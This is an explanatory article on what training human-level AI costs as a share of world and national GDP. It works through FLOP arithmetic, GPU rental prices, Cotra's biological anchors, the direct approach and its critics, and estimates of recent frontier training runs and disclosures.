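# The cost of training human-level AI compared with world GDP, and who could pay for it

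## Training runs, their cost and what to compare them with

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A developer feeds text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The largest runs have become so expensive that people now use their price to judge who can build advanced AI. Forecasters have also asked what it would cost to train a system that matches people at most intellectual work, how that cost compares with the world's annual output, and who could pay it.

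Estimates of the cost of training human-level AI as a share of GDP vary widely. Some of the variation comes from disagreement about how much computation training takes, but a good deal comes from people pricing different things (one run, a year of research or a fleet of data centres) and dividing by the GDP of different economies.

### Counting the arithmetic

Before training, a model is a very long list of random numbers, called parameters, and a formula for combining them with an input. In pretraining, the developer feeds it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and software then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction less wrong. In post-training, the developer trains the model further using worked examples, human ratings, and problems whose answers a program can check. Running the finished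 model for users is called inference, and its cost is separate from the cost of training.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. For each token, each parameter needs about two FLOP to predict the next token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Pretraining compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Pretraining a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 1e26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the calculation counts only those. Post-training requires additional compute.

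Outsiders often don't know how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on. They can still estimate the compute used in training by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that speed the developer achieved.

### Three prices for one model

The cost of training a model depends on whether it includes the full price of the chips, which the developer keeps after a training run of a few months. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $800 million to acquire, while the training run cost about $40 million.

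The smaller figure covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Chips lose value even if nothing breaks, because newer ones do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues put the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a year-old chip worth about 72% of its purchase price. At that rate, a three-month run on new hardware uses up about 8% of the purchase price, and a one-month run less than 3%. The hardware therefore costs about twelve times as much as the three-month run and nearly forty times as much as the one-month run. Across their sample, the hardware cost ten to a hundred times as much as the run, not counting buildings and power lines.

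*Run cost* is the price of the chip time, energy and wear that one final run uses, and *build cost* is the money needed up front for chips, buildings and power. *Programme cost* is a developer's total yearly spending on compute, including experiments, abandoned runs and inference. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, but this covers only one model and excludes the compute used to serve users. Salaries are a separate expense. In the four models they examined most closely, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost, counting company shares as part of their pay.

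### The formula

The quickest estimate of run cost treats every chip-hour as rented:

dollars = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price per chip-hour)

The cost of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, has a top speed of about 1e15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Large jobs don't reach that speed because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. A reasonable estimate of utilisation is 40%, at which one H100 performs 1e15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44e18 FLOP in an hour. At $2 an hour, a dollar buys 7.2e17 FLOP. A run of 1e26 FLOP therefore costs about $140 million, 1e28 about $14 billion, and 1e30 about $1.4 trillion.

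A price of $2 an hour is now too low for a short rental. The H100's implied rental price was $2.95 an hour in the last week of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, every run costs nearly 50% more than at $2. The table also gives the number of H100s needed to finish each run in 100 days, and the cost at $2.95 an hour as a share of 2026 output.

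| Compute of the run | H100s for a 100-day run | Cost at $2.00 | Cost at $2.95 | Share of world output | Share of US GDP | Share of Chinese GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 FLOP | 29,000 | $139 million | $205 million | 0.00016% | 0.0006% | 0.001% |
| 1e28 FLOP | 2.9 million | $13.9 billion | $20.5 billion | 0.016% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 1e30 FLOP | 290 million | $1.39 trillion | $2.05 trillion | 1.6% | 6.3% | 9.5% |

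The hourly price used here is probably right to within a factor of two or three. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Longer commitments cost less per hour. One-year H100 contracts were $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026 (SemiAnalysis, *The Great GPU Shortage*). Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimates in *Adding It Up* that five-year deals for whole data centres pay only a quarter to just under half of the short-term rate. Owning chips also costs less than renting them from a public cloud. Cottier and colleagues got figures about twice as high from cloud prices as from depreciation and energy. The $2.95 column is therefore an upper estimate for a company that trains on its own chips.

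The cost also depends on the chip. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory, but it rented for $6.88 an hour in that same November week, which would put a 1e26 run at about $480 million. Nvidia's newer B200 rented for $9.52, so it is cheaper to train on than the H100 only if it does more than 3.2 times as much work per hour. An H100 runs about twice as fast at the lower precision of 8 bits, which would roughly halve the cost if the model trained equally well.

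The bottom row needs the most caution because it multiplies today's price for one more chip by 290 million chips, and renting that many would raise the price. Ordinary commercial demand was enough to produce the 40% rise that SemiAnalysis recorded over five months. Prices can also fall, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Token prices are no guide to chip rents, since the two moved in opposite directions during 2026 (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*).

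### Dividing by an economy

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. In its October forecasts, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects GWP to pass $128 trillion in 2026, with $32.64 trillion from the United States and $21.55 trillion from China. These figures, as compiled in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), are the denominators in the table.

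A government that pays for a training programme alone can draw only on its own country's output, so comparing the cost with gross world product (GWP) makes it look more affordable than it is. The run that costs 1.6% of GWP would cost 6.3% of American GDP.

GDP is also a yearly flow, while a training run is a one-off expense. Spread over four years, $2 trillion is 0.4% of GWP a year. The share is much larger if we count the full cost of buying the hardware. Halving the rental figure for the 1e30 run to approximate an owner's cost, then applying the depreciation rate above to a 100-day run, gives a hardware cost of about $12 trillion. That is 9% of a year's GWP and over a third of American GDP, though the buyer would still own the machines afterwards. The estimate is crude, since nobody will buy 290 million chips of a 2022 design, but it shows that the same project could correctly be quoted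 at 1.6% of GWP for the run or 9% for the hardware.

The cost of the 1e30 run as a share of China's GDP depends on whether that GDP is converted at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for the lower price of things like haircuts and building work in China. Statistics Times' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026), which uses the IMF's October 2025 forecasts, puts China's 2026 GDP $11.2 trillion below America's at market rates and $11.7 trillion above it at PPP. American GDP is the same on both measures, so switching to PPP roughly doubles China's GDP, to about $44 trillion, and lowers the cost of the run from 9.5% of GDP to below 5%.

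Whether to measure China's GDP at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP) depends on what a training run has to buy. Imported chips cost the same in dollars whoever buys them. Engineers, construction and electricity are cheaper in China, but electricity made up only 2% to 6% of development cost in the models that Cottier and colleagues analysed. Market rates therefore give the better comparison for a run on foreign hardware, and PPP becomes more suitable as China makes more of its own chips. Market-rate figures also change with the currency. The projections in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) hold real exchange rates at their average for August 2026, and a weaker yuan would lower China's GDP in dollars even if its output stayed the same.

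Companies have no GDP, so people use their revenue instead, which overstates what they can pay. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion to build and could bring in $40 billion a year. That revenue matches what customers pay on contracts of three to six months, but longer contracts bring in less. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the five-year contracts on file bring in $9.7 billion to $18.7 billion per gigawatt a year, while the build cost spread over five years is $8.6 billion to $11.4 billion a year. At the low end, the owner may make no profit even before paying for power and staff. Free cash, meaning what remains after a company has paid for new equipment, is even lower at the start. The owner pays out $50 billion before the first customer arrives, so even a venture that later makes good money has negative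 free cash that year and none to spend on a training run.

### Forecast or observation

The formula so far gives the price of a quantity of computation. Whether that is also the price of human-level AI depends on how human-level AI is defined and whether someone has already built it.

Human-level AI here means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. Companies usually call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Many cost estimates are instead for transformative AI, which would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. A model could match a good lawyer or programmer for years before it transformed the economy, if firms were slow to adopt it or if physical work limited output.

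On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Horne (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company has not officially called the model AGI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a narrower claim, that Astra is the automated AI research intern he had wanted, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

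Much of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman himself calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks nobody could ever agree on a definition and that the term has become marketing. The rest of the disagreement is about performance. Fried thought it was still unclear how well Astra would handle advanced real-world work without critical errors. The demonstrations were also all of computer work, such as formatting a contract, laying out a circuit board or drafting a tax return. Such tasks go a long way towards "most intellectual work" but fall short of the charter's "most economically valuable work", much of which is manual.

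OpenAI said that Astra came out of its biggest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. Running 100,000 chips for a day uses 2.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $7 million at the H100's November price or $23 million at the B200's. If the run took a hundred days, it would cost between $0.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anyone who accepts Brockman's view can therefore treat the cost of a training run for human-level AI as already observed, and it is at most about 0.002% of GWP.

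Anyone who rejects his view still has to forecast the cost of human-level AI. Astra's training cost isn't a firm lower limit, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for a given ability. We can also only forecast the cost of transformative AI, since GWP has grown by roughly $20 trillion since 2023, or about 6% a year before adjusting for inflation, and that doesn't look like a second industrial revolution. To forecast that cost, we first have to estimate how many FLOP transformative AI would take.

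## Theoretical estimates of the compute human-level AI needs

Most theoretical estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI (TAI) start from the human brain, which in 2020 was the only working example of human-level intelligence. Ajeya Cotra produced the most influential of these estimates, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then the year in which somebody could afford it.

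### From the speed of a brain to the size of a training run

The calculation begins with how fast the brain computes. Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith estimated this in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), consulting more than 30 experts and using four methods. He modelled the brain's mechanisms, scaled up from software that can already do the job of some parts of the brain, calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and looked at how much information passes between neurons. He concluded that 1e15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does.

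Such estimates start from a rough count of the signals between neurons in the brain. A brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, which makes 1e13 to 2e15 signals a second. Estimates of the brain's compute vary widely because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to match one signal. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a blogger's summary of the debate, gives Carlsmith's range as 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second.

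Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed is about the top speed of one H100 chip. Running human-level AI might therefore be cheap, but the cost of training it is still an open question.

Cotra allowed for machines being less efficient than brains. Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, had found that human-made devices tend to use 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. But AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, used about as much computation as a bee's brain and struck her as about as sophisticated as a bee. She settled on ten times the brain's rate of computation, or 1e16 FLOP per *subjective second*. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which is three or four words when reading.

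Cotra used that speed to estimate how many parameters the model would need. Neural networks typically do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she reckoned that a model would have to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second to keep up with human speech and reactions. That implies between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Her central estimate was 3e14, which is 300 times as many as the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.

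The training compute then follows from a formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

Larger models need more data. Cotra estimated from existing models that training takes about 1,700 × parameters^0.8 data points. The compute estimate also depends on the *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience a model needs before the training process can tell whether a change made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but may be years for running a company well.

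Her own example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3e9 parameters, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives 3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 2e25 FLOP. She thought a dollar could buy 1e17 FLOP in 2020, so the run would have cost $200 million, and she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

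The transformative model, with 3e14 parameters, would need about 6.5e14 data points. Multiplying by 1e16 gives 6.5e30 FLOP for every second of horizon. The total is about 2e34 FLOP for a one-hour horizon and 2e38 FLOP for a one-year horizon. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

She thought short horizons would be enough to automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service and routine coding. She doubted they would be enough for transformative AI, because models at the time learned slowly. AlphaStar played 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players train for only a few years. A transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar work about as fast as a person can. Evolution probably gave animals that ability through feedback that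 arrived once a generation, which suggests a horizon of months or years.

Cotra listed several ways round this. People can immediately reward behaviour whose benefits come later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Skills can also carry over from short problems to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota beat people at matches of about 20 minutes after training with a horizon of about two minutes.

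### The six anchors

Three of Cotra's six anchors use the formula, one each with a short, medium and long horizon. The other three replace part or all of it with a quantity from biology. The medians and weights in the table are from a 2022 summary of the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Each weight is the probability Cotra gave to that anchor.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
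|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does while growing up, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback every 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback over years | 1e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 1e37 | 20% |
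| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Some other summaries give the short horizon 20% and the long horizon 15%. Either set of weights puts the overall median at roughly 3e34 FLOP, within the medium-horizon anchor. The medians for the medium and long horizons are several times lower than multiplying the single numbers above would give, probably because Cotra combined whole probability distributions.

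The lifetime anchor, which is based on the computation a human brain performs by age 32, needed the most adjustment. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second performs about 1e24 FLOP in that time, which is roughly a billion seconds. AlphaStar's training run had already used about a tenth of that, and nobody thought AlphaStar was close to transformative. Cotra multiplied the figure by about 1,000 to allow for the inefficiency of human designs, then raised the median further, to 1e28 FLOP, because the resulting range still included amounts of compute that developers had already tried.

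For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 1e21 creatures with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. For the genome anchor, she used the genome's 750 million bytes as the parameter count. The resulting model is tiny, but it learns from feedback as slow as natural selection's, so its total training compute is higher than the short-horizon anchor's.

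The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion. A weighted median over a range that wide depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgement.

### When somebody could afford it

In the report, three trends narrow the gap between the compute needed and what developers can afford. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys 1e17 FLOP in 2020 and 4e17 in 2025, and it levels off after about a millionfold improvement. Better methods halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a total reduction of between 10 and 100,000 times, depending on the anchor. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which grows at 3% a year.

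If spending keeps doubling at a steady rate, it reaches about $180 billion in 2040 and hits the cap a few years later. Based on 2026 output, the cap for the United States would be $326 billion, or about 0.25% of gross world product.

The 1% covers only the cost of the final training run. Cotra started from the costs of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme and supposed that a government might spend 1% of GDP a year for five years on transformative AI. She also supposed that the whole project would cost five times as much as its final run, so the run would cost 1% of a single year's GDP. A developer that reached this cap would therefore spend 5% of a year's GDP on the whole project.

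A reader of the draft asked why Cotra had not tied the cap to gross world product (GWP). She replied in the comments that she had considered it, but that using GWP made her want to lower the percentage, because she expected coordination across the whole world to be weaker than within something the size of a nation. She chose GDP mainly because it offered more historical comparisons. She was unsure about the choice and suggested another method, estimating the profit a company could expect from a transformative model and working out how much it should rationally invest. She guessed that real spending would more likely fall below that amount than exceed it, because companies can raise only limited capital.

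At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the median requirement of 3e34 FLOP would have cost $300 quadrillion in 2020, about 2,300 times the GWP of 2026. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and the compute needed halves every three, the cost falls by about 40% a year and reaches $300 billion around 2047. The full model, in which these trends flatten out, has a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, with about an 8% chance that it arrives before 2030 and a 78% chance before 2100.

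At today's H100 price of $2.95 an hour, a dollar buys 4.9e17 FLOP, so the same run would cost about $61 quadrillion, or 480 times GWP. This estimate includes the savings from cheaper chips but not the much larger savings from better methods.

### An estimate without biology

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which builds on a 2023 framework by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, starts from the measured performance of language models. In the framework, a judge reads a text one token at a time and tries to work out whether a person or a model wrote it. The worse the model is at predicting human writing, the more evidence each token gives the judge. If a token shifts the odds by 0.1% on average, the judge needs about 2,200 tokens to reach odds of nine to one.

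Scaling laws are measured relationships that show how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows. The direct approach uses them to estimate how much compute a model would need before a judge could no longer tell its output from a person's over the length of a demanding piece of work, such as a scientific paper. According to *Now this is forecasting*, a guide to the method, the main assumption is that a model whose output passes for a human scientist's can do the scientist's job.

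That standard is probably stricter than it has to be. A model could do excellent science even if readers could easily tell that a machine wrote its papers, which is why Epoch AI describes the result as an upper bound on the compute needed. Barnett adjusted it downwards to reach his own estimate of about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 methods, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1,000. At $2.95 per H100-hour, that run would cost 1.6 times GWP, without allowing for progress since 2023.

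Barnett's result is close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor, though hers assumes 2020 methods. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates extrapolate from how language models scale, and Barnett's margin of error spans roughly 1e29 to 1e35 FLOP.

### Whether biology constrains the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The piece is written as a series of imagined conversations and opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* projected strong AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. In his view, the requirement depends on what engineers know how to build, and a new idea can change it by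 a large factor.

He noted that Cotra's forecast put the compute needed at about ten trillion times that of a single brain, which earlier forecasters had used as their benchmark. If an estimate based on the brain can differ that much from the brain's own computation, the brain does not constrain it.

The imagined representative of Open Philanthropy answers that the figure is only a soft upper bound, since better ideas could reduce the compute needed. Yudkowsky replies that if better ideas are likely to arrive, the median date of 2050 is predictably too late. He adds that if not knowing how to build such a system means it takes more compute than the anchors suggest, the estimate isn't an upper bound.

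Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the report on narrower grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but valued the method because it shows roughly when brute force would become affordable if nobody found anything better. In a reply to Yudkowsky, he added that this reasoning doesn't require transformative AI to come from the machine-learning methods of 2020.

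Karnofsky's defence works reasonably well for forecasting dates. Someone who thought transformative AI was centuries away would have to explain why training on that scale would fail, or why nobody would pay for it. The defence is less useful for estimating costs, because a ceiling of 480 times GWP is too high to show whether a company could pay. Runs costing $2 billion and $200 trillion would both fall below it.

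### How the parameters have fared

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander asked why a model with such good premises had produced a date that now looked about twenty years too late. He compared Cotra's assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could automate the economy, with what Epoch AI later measured.

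Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of compute. Cotra's curve implies about $1.4 billion for the most expensive run of 2026, within the $0.7 billion to $2.3 billion range estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra. Her spending forecast was not an obvious one, given that the median forecast in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute was $35 million for the most expensive run by 2024. Her hardware trend implies about 6e17 FLOP per dollar by late 2026, between what an H100 delivers per dollar at $2.95 an hour and at $2 an hour.

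The forecasters made a large error about algorithmic progress. They expected methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI found that they became three times as efficient each year. The compute used in the largest runs also grew 3.6 times a year. Together, these multiply what a training run can achieve by 10.7 each year, compared with the 3.6 that Alexander attributes to the forecasts.

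Cotra had warned that this was the part of the model she had studied least. Her main evidence was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers had optimised directly for that benchmark, and she expected slower gains on a task as broad as transformative AI. Later work instead found faster progress on harder tasks, which have more room for improvement. Even without her adjustment, the AlexNet rate implies a gain of only about 70% a year.

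The table applies both rates to each anchor from 2020 to 2026. Each figure is the cost of one training run, at $2.95 per H100-hour, as a share or multiple of 2026 GWP.

| Anchor | 2020 methods | Compute needed halves every 2.5 years | Compute needed falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 0.016% | 0.003% | 0.00002% |
| Short horizon | 1.6 times | 30% | 0.2% |
| Genome | 16 times | 3 times | 2% |
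| Medium horizon | 480 times | 91 times | 66% |
| Long horizon | 160,000 times | 30,000 times | 220 times |
| Evolution | 1.6 billion times | 300 million times | 2.2 million times |

At the measured rate, the median compute requirement costs about $84 trillion, compared with more than $11 quadrillion at Cotra's rate. A short-horizon training run costs about $280 billion, which is already below her cap of 1% of US GDP. Applying the measured rate over three years lowers Barnett's estimate to about 6% of gross world product.

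The lifetime anchor is probably too low. It implies that training a transformative model would now cost about $28 million, and developers have spent far more than that on single runs without transforming the economy. If Astra's run used 100,000 H100s for 100 days, it performed about 3.5e26 FLOP, equivalent to about 2.5e29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 25 times the lifetime anchor and 400 times less than the short-horizon anchor. Newer chips would bring the run closer to the short-horizon anchor. Anyone who regards Astra as human-level would conclude that most of Cotra's anchors were too high, though she was estimating the compute needed to transform the economy, which is a harder target.

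Alexander thinks the choice of anchor mattered little, because the extremes roughly cancel out and a version of the model with only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same dates. He also argues that the short-horizon anchor can be ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have moved on to tasks that take hours. But the length of the tasks a model can complete is different from the interval between pieces of feedback in its training, as the Dota system showed in a small way. A model could learn from short-horizon feedback and still finish a day's work, so the short-horizon anchor could still be right.

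Some critics found the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole forecast depended on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, and added in passing that the figure for algorithmic progress had little support. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that methods would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed numbers instead of ranges for quantities such as the halving times. Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late, but Alexander sees no sign so far of the change of paradigm that Yudkowsky expected.

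*The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (Crox, 2025) found that inputs to AI development had been growing five times faster than Davidson's model assumed. Updating the model moved its forecast for full automation of the economy from around 2040 to 2030, partly because the update lowered the compute requirement. Crox judged that AI could already automate something like 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, and in the model, this is evidence that the rest will take less compute than Davidson had thought.

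Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026) passes on a reader's objection to the starting year in Cotra's estimate. The reader, David Schneider-Joseph, argues that many of the comparisons she used to estimate how inefficient machines are relative to brains, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If so, "2020 methods" is an arbitrary label, and nobody knows how many years of progress to subtract from the requirement. At a threefold improvement a year, moving the starting date by five years changes the cost of the run by a factor of 243.

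## What frontier training runs have actually cost

Leading developers usually keep secret how much compute they used to train their models, so most published costs of training runs are outsiders' estimates. These are still much less uncertain than the theoretical estimates. The two main methods of estimating a past run's cost give results that differ by about a factor of two, while Cotra's anchors differ by up to thirteen orders of magnitude.

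### How outsiders price a run

Cottier and colleagues selected 41 models from a database of 796 notable AI models. Each of the 41 came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and ranked among the ten most compute-intensive in the world at the time. They also collected 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of hardware, and used them to estimate costs in three ways.

Their preferred method is the one behind the run costs quoted earlier, depreciation plus energy. They calculate the depreciation like this:

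hardware cost of run ≈ value of one chip at the start × total chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

A chip loses value at a yearly rate of 0.32 when the run begins. Its value includes its share of the server and the network, which roughly doubles the price of the chip alone. If that total is $40,000, the chip loses about $3,500 in value over a hundred days of training, while renting an H100 for the same period at November's price would cost about $7,100.

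The simpler rental method multiplies chip-hours by a cloud company's price. Cottier and colleagues think its higher figures overstate what large developers pay, because those developers own their hardware or negotiate private deals.

For four models, they also estimated the cost of the whole development effort. They scaled up the compute of the final run to allow for experiments and failed attempts, then added staff costs. To estimate those, they counted the contributors named on each model's paper, assumed that a typical contributor spent about 20% of their working time on the model, and valued a year of that person's work at about $330,000, including shares.

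On average, AI chips account for 44% of the cost of a final run, the rest of the servers for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. Only the wider calculation includes staff costs. In that calculation, computing hardware makes up 47% to 64% of the total and staff most of the rest. The staff share hardly changed between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, even though the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development from $4 million to $90 million. Cottier and colleagues caution against predicting future staff shares from four models.

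As of mid-2024, the most expensive publicly announced training runs were for GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. The Gemini figure is less certain because Google trains on its own chips, TPUs, which it doesn't sell. Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate of the chips' value from manufacturing costs and a high one from the prices of comparable Nvidia chips, then took the geometric mean. For the 2021 TPU, the two estimates were $2,203 and $12,119, so the figure they used could be wrong by more than a factor of two in either direction.

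### The billion-dollar forecast

Across the 41 models, the cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimating costs from rental prices gives almost the same growth rate. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the estimate to a factor of about three a year.

Cottier and colleagues extended that trend from GPT-4 and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, with a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion.

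That date is now a few weeks away, and the forecast looks about right, though no developer has confirmed it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at around $500 million. That is more than the trend's figure of about $300 million for that month, but the difference is smaller than the usual gap between rental and ownership costs.

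The earlier estimate of $0.7 billion to $2.3 billion for GPT-6 Astra assumed a hundred-day run at short-term rental prices. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, which are cheaper. Halving the range to allow for this gives roughly $0.35 billion to $1.2 billion. A billion-dollar run is therefore plausible, but the whole range depends on the length of the run, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

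In April 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about half that much to train, slightly less than Grok 4.

### Anthropic's disclosure

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train the company's Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and some took far less, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

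A run of 1e26 FLOP costs between $139 million and $205 million at the H100 prices used earlier. Anthropic also trains on other chips, so its actual cost may differ. But it has apparently been producing some of the world's best models for much less than the forecast $1 billion.

The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification from McCandlish that backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, relayed in *backslashN's Shortform*. It doesn't cover every model, and Anthropic hasn't named the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the size of frontier models, commented under that post that the wording allows Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, to be exceptions, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He thinks the Opus versions the figure covers are probably 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

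Some outsiders had guessed from Anthropic's total supply of compute that Mythos took about 1e27 FLOP, which would cost $1.4 billion to $2 billion at rental prices. That guess could still be right if Mythos is one of the exceptions. Nesov uses a lower figure of 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, which would cost $420 million to $615 million. Anthropic's statement doesn't resolve this threefold disagreement, so it's unclear whether the company has already paid for a billion-dollar run. Nesov guesses that the larger model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5e27 FLOP, which would cost $2 billion to $3 billion.

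A developer's total supply of chips is weak evidence about the size of any single run. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips OpenAI has from the power capacity of its data centres, assuming that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia sold that year. Google DeepMind's supply is harder to estimate because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products, so Epoch AI gives a range of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for late 2025. In a hundred days, a fleet of that size could perform 3.5e27 to 8.6e27 FLOP. That is an upper limit on what DeepMind could have trained in that time, and the actual run could have been a hundred times smaller if most of the fleet was used for something else.

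Prices and profit margins are another source of evidence. Nesov had estimated the size of the Opus 4 models partly from how large they could be if Anthropic was to earn its reported margin on each token, which led him to a training run of about 3e26 FLOP at 8-bit precision. After McCandlish's disclosure, he changed his assumptions about the precision of the arithmetic, how efficiently the chips serve users and how much text Anthropic used per parameter. His new guess is half the chip time, equivalent to 25,000 H100s, down from 50,000. This also halves the estimated cost, which depends on chip time rather than the FLOP count. Because the method has three adjustable assumptions, it could have produced either figure, so it needs a disclosure like McCandlish's to constrain it.

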